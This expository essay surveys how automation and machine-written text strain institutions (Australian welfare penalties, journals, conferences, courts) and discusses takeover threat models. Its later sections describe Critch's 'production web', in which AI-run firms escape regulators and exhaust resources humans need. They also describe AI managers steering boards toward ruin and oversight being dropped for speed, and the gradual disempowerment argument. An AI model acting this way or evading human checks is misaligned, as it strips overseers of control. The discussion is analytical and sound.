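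The Ombudsman traced the error to assumptions within the employment department. Policy staff thought the lawyers drafting the amendment knew how the automated process worked, and the lawyers thought policy staff understood what the amendment meant. The agencies' quality checks did not catch the error. By July 2024, when the department's secretary paused these cancellations, 964 people had unlawfully lost their payments. After the pause, another 45 lost theirs automatically under a different section of the law.

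Parliament had also ordered the secretary to set rules protecting people who use digital employment services. More than three years later, none existed. The department said it was waiting for government-wide rules on automated decisions, which the government was preparing in response to the Robodebt inquiry.

The cancellations ran for more than two years because the department was slow to notice the error and then, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman found, took too long to act on it. The department's secretary eventually paused them with a single order, without the years of litigation that Michigan needed. Fixing the system has been much slower. In the 2026 statement *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, the secretary, Simon Duggan, committed the department to adding human decision-making at key points before it brings back the penalties that require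 discretion. He expected those penalties to return in early 2027, about two and a half years after the pause and almost five years after parliament changed one word.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations confirms that two other penalties resumed on 26 October 2026. One cancels the payments of people who do not get back in touch with employment services within four weeks. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) says the department cancelled more than 80,000 payments under the returning rules in one year before the pause. It objects that the department has not shown how its new process prevents unlawful decisions. The government has invited more than 50,000 people to apply for compensation, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026).

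## How cheap machine-written text changes the institutions that receive it

While welfare agencies in Australia and Michigan automated the decisions they sent out, other institutions are changing because of the machine-written text people send them. In 2023 the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped accepting new stories because it was receiving so many generated by AI. As far as the editors could tell, many senders had pasted the magazine's guidelines into an AI model and submitted the result. *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (2026), by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, describes similar floods at newspapers, legislatures, courts, academic journals and employers. All of these institutions let many people write to them and rely on a few people to read the submissions.

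### What the effort of writing did

The effort of writing used to limit how much text institutions received. Suppose that publishing in a good journal is worth $10,000 to a researcher, and that preparing a paper takes time worth $2,000. Submitting is worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is above 20%. If AI cuts the cost to $50, that threshold falls to 0.5%, so even a very high rejection rate deters hardly anyone.

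Effort also helped readers choose. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence explained how a costly action can reveal ability if it costs able people less than it costs others. Suppose Ana and Ben apply for a job worth $100 to whoever gets it. Ana knows the work, so a tailored letter costs her $10 of effort. Ben would have to look everything up, which would cost him $60. The employer prefers a tailored letter to a generic one and tosses a coin if both send the same kind.

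Whatever the other applicant does, tailoring a letter raises the chance of getting the job by 50 percentage points, which is worth $50. Ana tailors hers because it costs her $10, Ben doesn't because it would cost him $60, and the employer hires Ana. If AI cuts both costs by four-fifths, to $2 and $12, Ben's letter still costs six times as much as Ana's, but it is now worth writing. Both send tailored letters, and the employer has to choose at random. The signal fails once Ben's cost drops below $50, well before writing is free.

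### Proposals on a freelance market

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied this kind of signal on Freelancer.com, where workers apply for short jobs by submitting a price and a written proposal. The data cover 2.7 million applications and about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024.

A language model measured tailoring by comparing each proposal with its job post and scoring it 0, 1 or 2 on nine questions. Five questions concerned tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood how complex the task was. The other four concerned general qualities such as clear English and relevant experience. The tailoring questions counted double, but a worker who had sent almost the same text to another employer got zero on them. In a small check, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were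 to each other.

Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, raising the score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as bidding $26 less. Workers who spent longer on a proposal scored higher and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. They took under a minute and a half on average to read the post and write the proposal, so even a little effort made the text informative. Employers paid for tailoring but were not clearly willing to pay for the general qualities, which suggests that they were looking for effort rather than good prose.

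In April 2023 the platform introduced its own AI writing tool. By spring 2024, proposals written with it averaged 11.9 points out of 18, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. Among these AI-written proposals, those that took longer scored lower. Across the market, scores no longer predicted whether a hired worker would do the job well, and the value of a higher score had fallen from $26 to about $15. The time a worker spent on a proposal still predicted good work, but employers cannot see that time. Applications per job rose from 29 to 63, though the study does not establish how much of the increase AI caused.

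Galdin and Silbert then built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if proposals revealed nothing. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. More able workers on the platform tend to have higher costs, so they lose work when employers choose mainly on price. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers ended up very slightly better off, because lower wages made up for hiring weaker workers.

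The actual harm to able workers may be smaller than these estimates, which are for a complete loss of the signal. Employers in 2024 still gave tailoring some weight, and the simulation includes no new way for them to recognise ability, such as a short paid trial. But if employers lose nothing, they have little reason to look for a replacement, and the platform offers its writing tool to paying members. An able worker cannot restore the signal alone, because employers cannot tell a careful proposal from a generated one.

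### Submissions to a journal

When an academic journal receives more text, volunteers do much of the extra work. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) report in *More Versus Better* that *Organization Science*, a management journal they help edit, received 42% more submissions between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. They label the earlier period "before ChatGPT", but ChatGPT came out near the middle of it, so the figure may understate the rise.

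They scored each abstract with Pangram, a commercial detector that rates text from 0% (human) to 100% (AI).

| Pangram score of abstract | Submissions after ChatGPT's release | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

About two in five of these submissions scored 15% or more, and by February 2026 more than half did. Editors invited revisions for about one in 32 papers from the highest group, compared with one in eight from the lowest group.

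AI may not have made those papers worse. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author, the AI score no longer had a significant effect on the editors' decisions, so heavy AI use may be more common among authors whose papers would have been weak anyway. They attribute nearly all of the growth in submissions to AI because the number of papers with little or no AI writing fell while the other groups grew. This pattern suggests that AI caused the growth but doesn't prove it, because some authors who now use AI would have submitted a paper without it.

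A comparison between business schools gives a better idea of the cause. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking schools by how much they published in a list of leading journals, and some schools then increased their output in those journals much more than others. After ChatGPT's release, the schools that had responded strongly to the ranking increased their AI-assisted submissions more than similar schools that had not. A school's response to the ranking is a rough measure of incentives, as Gartenberg and colleagues admit, but the result suggests that AI made it easier to pursue a reward that universities were already offering.

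To cope with machine-written submissions, *Organization Science* raised its number of deputy editors from six to eleven and roughly doubled its active senior editors to 60. More than 30% of recent reviews also show some use of AI. AI-written reviews focus more on theory and less on data than other reviews of the same paper. They had no detectable effect on decisions, probably because editors discounted them. Nearly all the articles the journal publishes still score as human-written, so its editors have kept most machine-written submissions out of print, but this has taken a great deal of extra unpaid work.

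### Detectors and the contest with writers

Gartenberg and colleagues cite an independent test in which the detector Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than one in 1,000 human texts as AI-written. It missed between 0.45% and 3.8% of AI texts, depending on which model had written them. If 100 of 1,000 papers were AI-written, a detector with those error rates would wrongly flag about one human-written paper and miss at most four AI-written ones. If only ten were AI-written, it would still wrongly flag about one human-written paper, so about one flag in 11 would be false.

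The test used models from 2025 or earlier, and its error rates are a poor guide to Pangram's accuracy on text that people and AI wrote together. Gartenberg and colleagues used AI to outline their own article and improve its phrasing, then revised it heavily, and the article scored only 8.8%. Pangram also cannot detect AI use in data analysis or background reading. When Gartenberg and colleagues checked 230 full manuscripts, those with low-scoring abstracts often contained much more AI writing in the body.

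Such errors matter less for tracking a trend across thousands of papers than for judging one author. Gartenberg and colleagues oppose automatic rejection based on a score, partly because authors would game it. An author could run the same detector and reword the paper until it passed. The detector's predictions would then be performative, meaning that acting on them would change the writing it had to classify, so error rates measured beforehand would no longer apply.

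An institution can instead use AI to judge the quality of a text, whoever wrote it. This saves readers' time, but senders have the same incentive to submit. A researcher who can produce a paper for $50 still gains by submitting it even if its chance of success is 1%, and can use AI to find out what the screening system rates highly.

### New entry rules at a computer science conference

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) faces a different difficulty, because AI can now produce papers that solve important open questions in theoretical computer science. In *Explaining the New Policies*, the STOC 2027 programme committee points out that people can generate such papers without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. A correct proof therefore no longer shows that its authors could explain it to an audience.

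STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. Two related conferences had just grown by 50% and 66% in a year, and the committee expected between 1,200 and 1,600 papers, or perhaps many more without new rules. After long debate, the committee's 99 members adopted several changes.

| Rule for 2027 | Committee's main reason |
|---|---|
| At most five papers per author | Leave time for proper discussion of each paper |
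| Authors' names visible to reviewers | Make authors stand behind their work |
| All submissions public | Discourage unfinished drafts and let reviewers use AI without breaching confidentiality |
| A video of an author explaining the paper | Check that the authors understand it |
| AI allowed for authors and reviewers, with disclosure | Help with research, explanation and checking |

In November 2026 the public list held 1,665 papers, according to STOC, about twice the earlier number and above the range the committee had expected. The cap on each person's submissions may have prevented a larger increase, but it doesn't limit how many people submit. The list may have shrunk later, since STOC's *Author Video Instructions* treat any paper without a video by 16 November as withdrawn.

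The video is a new signal of understanding, because authors who understand their proof can talk about it for 20 to 30 minutes fairly easily, while those who don't must first learn it. An author has to appear on screen, and reviewers may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. But authors may use AI to prepare the talk, and nobody is there to interrupt a speaker reading out an AI-written explanation. At 25 minutes each, watching all 1,665 videos once would take about seven hours per committee member. Reviewers don't have to watch them, but the requirement makes more work for careless authors whether or not they do.

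For 2027, ICLR, a large machine learning conference, limits each author to 20 papers, and anyone who has never published at a major AI conference to one. According to the STOC committee, ICLR still received 60,000 submissions, up from 20,000 the year before. A limit on newcomers is easy to enforce, but it is based on people's publication records, so a good first-time author with two papers can submit only one.

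### Courts

Courts have much less freedom than conferences to turn people away. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share brought by people without a lawyer had been about 11% for years but reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The increase was concentrated in case types that rely on formulaic documents and absent from more complex ones, as one would expect if AI were drafting the filings. *The New Pro Se*, a separate study of about 2.8 million filings, found a similar rise.

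The Decoder's *AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare* points out that the growth came despite a $405 filing fee. The cases also contain more motions, which take up judges' time, according to 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System*. It is not clear that better access has improved results. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that some research finds little effect on outcomes, while other data suggest that courts dismiss AI-drafted suits earlier and more often.

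Judges have begun to respond to AI-generated filings. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, now requires a human to review every filing that uses AI, as Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*. The rule restores some of the effort that filing used to take. In Florida, an appeals court prohibited a disbarred lawyer from filing anything more in his case without a lawyer after he allegedly flooded the trial court with documents, many of them AI-generated (Hill (2026), in *Disbarred attorney 'flooded' court with AI filings, panel says*). Each order of this kind restricts only one person and takes up judges' time.

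### Who benefits from cheap writing

Schneier and Sanders treat the flood of machine-written text as only partly harmful. They describe arms races between AI writing and AI screening, in which both sides keep adapting the same technology for opposite purposes. Employers use AI to assess AI-written applications, and academic reviewers use it to assess AI-written papers. Some of these arms races clearly do damage, for instance when invented cases clog the courts or when academic credit goes to the people most willing to submit fraudulent work.

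Wealthy people have always been able to pay for help with writing. Well-funded researchers hired editors, and many scientists whose first language is not English had to find the money to do the same. Privileged job seekers had help with their applications, and the powerful hired writers to put their case to politicians. AI gives similar help to nearly everyone. Schneier and Sanders think that is good, but they object when someone uses it to lie about identity or experience, cheat in an interview, or send a legislator hundreds of letters made to look as if they came from separate citizens. They judge each use by its effect on power. They approve of helping a citizen describe her own experience because it gives her a voice she lacked, but not of a company faking public opinion to add to the influence it already has.

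Schneier and Sanders see no way to withdraw the technology, because capable models run on a laptop. They also doubt that any editor or program can keep distinguishing human from machine writing. A magazine that wants only human authors will eventually have to accept work only from writers it trusts, while others can accept AI-assisted work under disclosure rules and use AI to help judge it. They therefore recommend that institutions adopt AI tools to help them cope with the volume and limit fraud, even though these tools will never solve the problem completely. *Clarkesworld* has reopened, and its editors say they can separate human from machine stories well enough, but nobody knows how long they will be able to do so.

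The test of power works well for fraud, but a signal can stop being informative even when nobody commits fraud. Ana and Ben were both honest, and AI helped Ben more than Ana, yet the employer learned less once both used it. Galdin and Silbert distinguish writing to inform from writing to persuade. A tenant who uses AI to explain what is wrong with her flat gives the reader facts that remain useful however many other tenants get the same help. A cover letter mostly serves to put one applicant ahead of another, so its advantage disappears when everyone has a good one.

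The evidence from *Organization Science* also weakens the hope that AI will make publishing more equal. Teams based entirely in countries where English is not the main language faced more rejections before review, and using AI did not narrow the gap. Among papers that reached reviewers, AI use was associated with more rejections for other teams but not for these, which is at most a modest benefit. If editors respond to the surge in submissions by relying on trusted names, people without connections could lose more than they gained from AI's help with writing.

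### Reaction and steering

These institutions noticed the change quickly because it arrived in their own inboxes, and most have a fair idea of its cause. They have found it harder to agree on what to protect. FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing, banned AI-generated text in 2026 and will allow it with disclosure in 2027 (Jacobs, Gama and colleagues, 2026, *Preparing for FAccT 2027*). The organisers of FOCS, a theory conference, are asking members which of its traditional goals, such as selecting the best papers, spreading results and introducing young researchers, should remain a priority (Rabani, Canetti and Servedio, *FOCS community survey*). A conference whose main goal is selecting papers might screen harder, whereas one whose main goal is bringing people together might accept more papers and give up some of its prestige.

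*Clarkesworld* closed submissions as an emergency reaction. STOC came closer to steering, since its committee named the problems it wanted to solve, called its rules experiments and promised to revise them. But the committee introduced all the rules at once, so it will struggle to tell which ones worked.

Journals and conferences also control only how papers are submitted and selected. Gartenberg and colleagues suggest that journals consider fees that rise with the number of papers an author has under review, with allowances for researchers with little money. In the earlier example, a $300 fee would raise the chance of acceptance needed to justify submitting a paper that costs $50 to produce from 0.5% to 3.5%. MoltJournal, the journal for AI researchers, requires submitters to review papers instead. Neither requirement changes the rewards for publishing, so Gartenberg and colleagues also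 want universities to disclose their publication bonuses, and to read candidates' papers when deciding on promotion instead of counting them. If only one university did this, it could fall in rankings that still count papers.

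## How competition and lost skills make changes hard to reverse

Competition can make a practice such as counting papers hard to abandon, even when most of the people involved dislike it. Lost skills can also make a change hard to reverse, because an organisation whose staff no longer know how to work without a program cannot simply switch it off. Both matter for the last of the five conditions for steering, which is acting before a change becomes irreversible.

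### Processes that don't depend on who takes part

The mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, coined the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that continues regardless of which agents carry out its steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one person, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is also agent-agnostic because different people lead at different moments and it hardly matters who. Anyone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to persuade the whole group to change plans than to stop that friend alone.

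Critch's main example is a story about a "production web" of automated firms. Software companies sell an assistant that recommends business decisions, and managers discover that it can run their staff directly. Firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated firms trade with one another until they need nothing from anyone else. Goods become cheap and plentiful, which makes it nearly impossible to prove in court that the firms harm consumers, and regulators lose track of the firms once they stop paying through ordinary banks. By the time people agree that the firms are working against human survival, they depend on them for basic needs and cannot shut them down. The firms then exhaust resources that people need but machines do not, such as farmland and drinking water.

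Critch then retells the story with the roles changed. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate to keep up and regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with loose rules attract so much business that stricter countries relax theirs. Every version ends the same way, which Critch attributes to competitive pressure. This pressure acts as a control loop, because a firm or country that moves more slowly than its rivals loses ground until it speeds up or is replaced. Since Critch wrote all the versions himself, their shared ending illustrates his idea but isn't evidence for it.

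Changing one participant may achieve little when firms compete. Suppose two firms each earn 10 a year while both have staff check their software's decisions. If one firm drops the checks and its rival keeps them, the first earns 14 and the rival earns 4. If both drop them, each earns 7. Each firm earns more by dropping the checks whatever the other does, so both end up with 7 although both would prefer 10. A firm whose board keeps the checks on principle then earns only 4 and loses much of its business to its unchecked rival. Even if both firms notice the problem, know its cause and agree on what they want, neither can fix it alone, but a rule that binds both would restore the 10.

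Critch wants researchers to improve the aims of individual AI systems and also to ease the competition, though he accepts that nobody has worked out how much competitive pressure is tolerable in a given industry. He also thinks a process that continues whichever companies take part can be useful. For example, he endorses a proposal for companies to compete at supplying regulation because that competition would continue in this way.

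### The cost of keeping people in charge

In the discussion of Critch's post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked why firms run by well-aligned AI, meaning AI that does what its owners want, would stop serving those owners. Such firms would also automate, trade quickly and reinvest most of their profits. But he argued that their owners could still decide how to spend the proceeds, and would not want to run out of drinking water. If an AI manager pleased its board while leading it to ruin, Christiano would consider that manager plainly misaligned. He thought the best remedy was to align each system better.

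Critch replied that boards could approve every step of the decline. Suppose a board meets regularly with its AI manager to check that the manager's decisions match what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the manager to proceed without meeting. The manager may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, and the board may accept this because its rivals have made the same choice. Every board would prefer that they all stop doing this, but they have no agreement that would make it possible.

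The disagreement depends on how much growth firms lose by keeping people in charge, and Christiano thought they would lose very little. Suppose two groups of firms start at the same size and earn the same return. One reinvests 99% of its profits, while the other reinvests 95% and spends the rest on people. When the first group has grown 10,000-fold, the second has grown about 6,900-fold and still owns about two-fifths of the total. If waiting for human approval instead made the second group grow half as fast as the first, it would have grown only 100-fold and would own about 1%.

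It may therefore be cheap to look after people but expensive to wait for them. The more owners can trust their systems to run unsupervised, the less firms must wait, so progress on alignment would weaken Critch's argument, though not necessarily defeat it. Nobody has measured these costs for a whole economy.

Governments could also intervene. Other participants in the discussion pointed out that a few large states have legal power over the leading companies, and that these states have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If honest AI advisers warned the leaders of these states that competition would kill them too, they would have a strong reason to agree on limits. Critch was less confident. His personal judgement was that a race between two or more cultures had at least a 10% chance of ending in human extinction this century.

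Some earlier cases support the idea that competition makes changes harder to reverse. Australia's employment department has no rival that can take its claimants, and its secretary paused the unlawful cancellations with one order. Journals and universities, which compete, have found it much harder to change what they reward. But competition cannot be the whole explanation, because the Australian government ran Robodebt for years with no competitor forcing it to.

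### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. The argument has six premises, and there is much less evidence for the later ones.

| Premise | Support so far |
|---|---|
| 1. Economies, cultures and states broadly produce what people want | Some evidence, but critics dispute how well they do it |
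| 2. They do so partly because people choose, and partly because they need people's work | Historical evidence |
| 3. If they need people less, they will serve people less | Forecast, based partly on oil-funded states |
| 4. AI will pursue existing harmful incentives more effectively | Early examples |
| 5. Losses of influence in one system will spread to the others | Historical examples without AI; the rest is forecast |
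| 6. People will end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes | Forecast |

The second premise distinguishes explicit control, such as voting, boycotting a company or buying one product instead of another, from implicit control, which people have because institutions cannot run without them. Workers' pay has made up about 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Firms need workers, and workers use their wages to buy what firms produce, so production follows what people want even if no manager cares about them. A strike is explicit control, but it works only because the employer needs the strikers.

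States also depend on people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and officials can refuse an order or apply it leniently. Robodebt showed on a small scale what can happen when automation removes this check. Culture depends on people too. Ideologies that ruin their followers have usually died out with them, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that this limit would weaken if AI systems could preserve and spread such ideologies.

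For the third premise, they compare a future state funded by AI companies with a rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil. A government that does not need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them, and it can use the oil money to keep the army and the wealthy loyal. Norway, however, became rich in oil and remained a democracy, probably because its democratic institutions came first, and many countries that adopt AI already have such institutions. But Norway still taxes its workers and employs people as police officers and judges. A state funded by AI companies that had also automated policing and the courts would depend on its citizens less than any oil state does.

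The business schools where AI seems to have made it easier to chase a publication ranking already provide some support for the fourth premise. Evidence for the fifth comes from industries such as tobacco, which for decades used its profits to influence legislation and public opinion. AI companies that profit from replacing workers would have similar reasons to oppose limits on doing so.

Such links also mean that a remedy in one system can shift the burden to another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the government taxes AI firms to pay everyone an income. The payments replace wages, but citizens who used to fund the government now depend on it for their living. To protect people from manipulative AI content, the government would need more power over what they may read and say. Giving voters more direct control over the government, to keep it in check, would also give more control to anyone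 who can manipulate voters. Kulveit and colleagues conclude only that redistribution makes people rely more on the state at a time when the state depends less on them, not that it is a mistake.

People might not notice that they are losing influence because they could be getting richer. If an economy grew tenfold while the share going to people fell from 60% to 12%, their total income would double. But their share of spending would fall by four-fifths, and they would lose much of their say over what the economy produces. People could also lose influence before they lose their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. Such teams could outcompete other workers on speed or cost even if their work reflects human values less well.

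Some critics think the argument's first premise is too generous, because they doubt that institutions now serve people well enough to be relied on to correct a problem. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, examined 1,779 American policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the citizens generally lost. If that is right, people have less power to resist than the argument assumes, and institutions are already weak before AI affects them. It also suggests that a state's need for its citizens' work and taxes protected their influence less than the second premise implies, so losing that protection would matter less. But Kulveit and colleagues claim only that institutions satisfy human preferences to some degree, and a further fall from a low level could still do serious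 harm.

The sixth premise goes furthest beyond the evidence. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish between transferring authority to AI, eroding human influence, and losing any realistic way to restore that influence. Each step needs its own evidence, because an agency may delegate many decisions and still keep the right to take them back, along with staff who could make them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that gradual disempowerment still lacks a formal framework that clearly defines it, even for military systems alone. Without one, researchers cannot say what observation would show whether the process had started.

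### Skill loss as a second lock

An agency's ability to take decisions back from automated systems depends partly on whether anyone still knows how to make them. Experienced staff may lose skills they no longer practise, and newcomers may never learn them. Kulveit and colleagues add that this decline can start before the software can do the job well. If students and employers expect AI to take over a job, they have less reason to pay for training in it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people increases the need for automation.

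Researchers have begun to measure the first two effects. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload could account for part of the fall.

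In a randomised experiment reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library, and half of them could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the programmers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The group with the assistant learned less of a new skill, rather than losing one they already had.

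*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) applies the idea to whole governments in a future where AI matches people at most mental work. In this account, AI-driven media draw attention to whatever crisis is most visible. Governments move money and experts from prevention to emergencies, and delegate more decisions to AI because human deliberation looks slow. They then become less able to question the AI's recommendations, so they delegate even more. The systems keep pursuing the values that people gave them years earlier, which officials no longer have the expertise to update.

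The model tracks capacity, *C*, which stands for an institution's ability to contest and change what AI recommends. *D* is the share of decisions it delegates, from 0 to 1. Each year,

new *C* = *C* × (1 − 0.08*D* − *a*),

where *a* is 0.09 if the institution leaves its capacity unused and 0 otherwise. The 8% yearly loss therefore applies only when the institution delegates everything, and disuse adds a separate 9%.

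| Situation | Yearly loss | Years until capacity halves | Capacity left after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of decisions delegated, capacity still in use | 4% | 17 | 44% |
| All decisions delegated, capacity still in use | 8% | 8.3 | 19% |
| All decisions delegated, capacity unused | 17% | 3.7 | 2% |

An institution that delegates everything but has its staff keep practicing their skills, perhaps through regular exercises, would lose half its capacity in just over eight years. Sahoo also assumes a threshold below which rebuilding costs too much for any institution to attempt. In the main simulation, capacity falls to this threshold after 15 to 20 years. With lower loss rates it takes 40 to 50 years, and with higher ones 8 to 12.

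Sahoo's equation contains no term for learning, so capacity can only fall or stay level, and any steady loss eventually takes it below any threshold above zero. The equation therefore guarantees that capacity crosses the threshold in all three scenarios, a result Sahoo considers reassuring for the model. If training restored 8% of the missing capacity each year, an institution that lost 8% of its remaining capacity a year would instead settle at half its original capacity, where gains and losses match. Institutions can rebuild, though slowly. The Australian employment department, for example, is putting human judgement back into its penalty decisions.

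### How well the 8% fits the evidence

Sahoo supports the loss rates with studies of outsourcing, privatisation and memory, but several citations don't fit the claims. For the claim that complex skills fade by 10–20% a month without practice, Sahoo cites an article called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. The source for a loss rate of 8% a year from the privatisation of British prisons is a book published in 1989, three years before the first privately run prison in Britain opened. The source for the capability lost when staff change roles is a paper about superintelligence and corporate capitalism.

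Sahoo also cites an experiment as showing that people's ability to correct an AI's decisions fell by 10–15% a month, but uses it to support a loss of 10–15% a year. A loss of 10% a month would compound to 72% in a year.

A test against the US federal budget also uses figures that are inconsistent with total federal spending. Sahoo reports that spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from about 86% of all federal spending to 52%. If $150 billion had been 86% of the budget, the whole budget would have been about $174 billion, but the government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007.

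The 8% is an assumption, and the newer measurements do not supply a better number. The Polish doctors' results fell by about a fifth within months, which is much faster than 8% a year. But a sudden fall may level off, for instance if doctors simply look less carefully when the AI is absent, whereas Sahoo assumes losses that compound for decades. Two measurements are not enough to tell a single drop from the start of a long decline. Researchers would need to retest the same doctors over several years and measure how quickly they recover after working without AI. Unlike a doctor, an institution can also hire people who trained elsewhere, as long as that training continues.

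### How much time slow adoption leaves

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that change will come fast enough to overwhelm institutions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and changing how organisations work. The last step takes longest. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electricity because owners first had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread over decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and many people to move into jobs that involve controlling AI. Rapid progress in the models since then does not refute this, because their claim is about what organisations do with them.

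They also question whether competition always rewards recklessness. Uber and Cruise both gave up developing their own driverless cars after serious accidents, while the more cautious Waymo stayed in business. A comment on Critch's post adds that his stories assume firms always adopt the most efficient method, but large firms can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to automation. These are good reasons to doubt the speed of the production web. However, competition favours caution mainly when a failure is visible and harms the firm, and software that keeps a landlord's rents too high causes no visible accident.

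AI writing spread through submissions to *Organization Science* in about three years, while the Dutch student grants agency took about two decades to automate its decisions. Writing with AI requires no new buildings or committee approval, so Narayanan and Kapoor's historical comparison applies better to government offices than to individual authors.

The Dutch case also shows that having time to reverse a change is not enough. Politicians could have changed course while officials who knew the old way of working were still there, but the politicians never noticed where the separate steps were leading.

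## Whether people notice and understand these processes

Dutch politicians might have noticed where the automation of student grants was leading if they had looked at all the steps together. Experiments suggest that this is not always enough, because people often misjudge a slow process even when it is small, they know its rules, and their own decisions drive it.

### The beer distribution game

The best-known experiment of this kind uses a board game that business students have played since the 1960s. Four players run a beer supply chain as the retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Each week customers order beer from the retailer, who orders from the wholesaler, and so on up to the factory. Beer usually arrives at least four weeks after a player orders it. Each case in stock costs a player $0.50 a week, and each case owed but not yet delivered costs $1. Players may not talk to one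 another, and only the retailer sees what customers order. Customers order four cases a week for the first four weeks and eight a week after that.

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman 1987; journal version 1989) analysed 11 supply-chain games played by students and executives. Orders grew as they passed up the chain. At the peak, factories were ordering an average of 32 cases a week, although customers never ordered more than eight. Stocks ran out and then piled up. The average team's costs were ten times those of a simple ordering rule that Sterman simulated with the same limited information.

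Most players ordered too much because they took little account of beer that was already on its way. On average, they counted only about a third of it. Suppose a wholesaler is 12 cases short and deliveries take four weeks. If she orders 12 cases every week until the first delivery arrives, she will have ordered 48. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes.

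After each game the players sketched what they thought customers had ordered. Most drew a wave that rose to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then collapsed. They had noticed the trouble at once, but they blamed customers for swings they had produced themselves, and some did not believe the true figures when they saw them. Many thought they needed better forecasts of demand, but even a perfect forecast would not help a player who ignores the beer on order.

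Overreacting is more understandable when players don't know what customers will do. But in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) told everyone how likely each level of demand was, and orders still swung more widely further up the chain. A stronger objection is that real managers keep order books. Sterman agrees that they don't forget what they have ordered, but he thinks the same problem arises across whole markets. In commercial construction, for example, each developer knows its own plans but not how many rivals are building for the same tenants.

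Advice from several AI systems can add to the confusion. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, had 26 people play a seven-minute naval battle game in which they divided five aircraft between attack and defence. One AI advised on attack and another on defence, and each decision affected the later ones. Players changed their strategy more after a bad game than after a good one. But they often changed decisions that had little to do with the failure, and tended to blame one of the two advisers. The sample is small, but the error is the same as in the beer game.

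### A task to try

The beer game is hard partly because it involves delays and other players, but people also make mistakes with a process that has neither. This table shows how many people entered and left a shop in each of 12 minutes.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering | 9 | 10 | 9 | 14 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 8 |
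| Leaving | 8 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 15 | 12 |

In which minute were the most people in the shop, and in which minute were the fewest?

For the first six minutes, more people enter the shop than leave, so it fills. The two numbers are equal in minute 7, and after that more people leave. The shop is therefore fullest in minute 7, with 12 more people than at the start, and emptiest at the end of minute 12, with 12 fewer. Anyone who answered minute 2 or minute 9 picked the minute when the shop was filling or emptying fastest.

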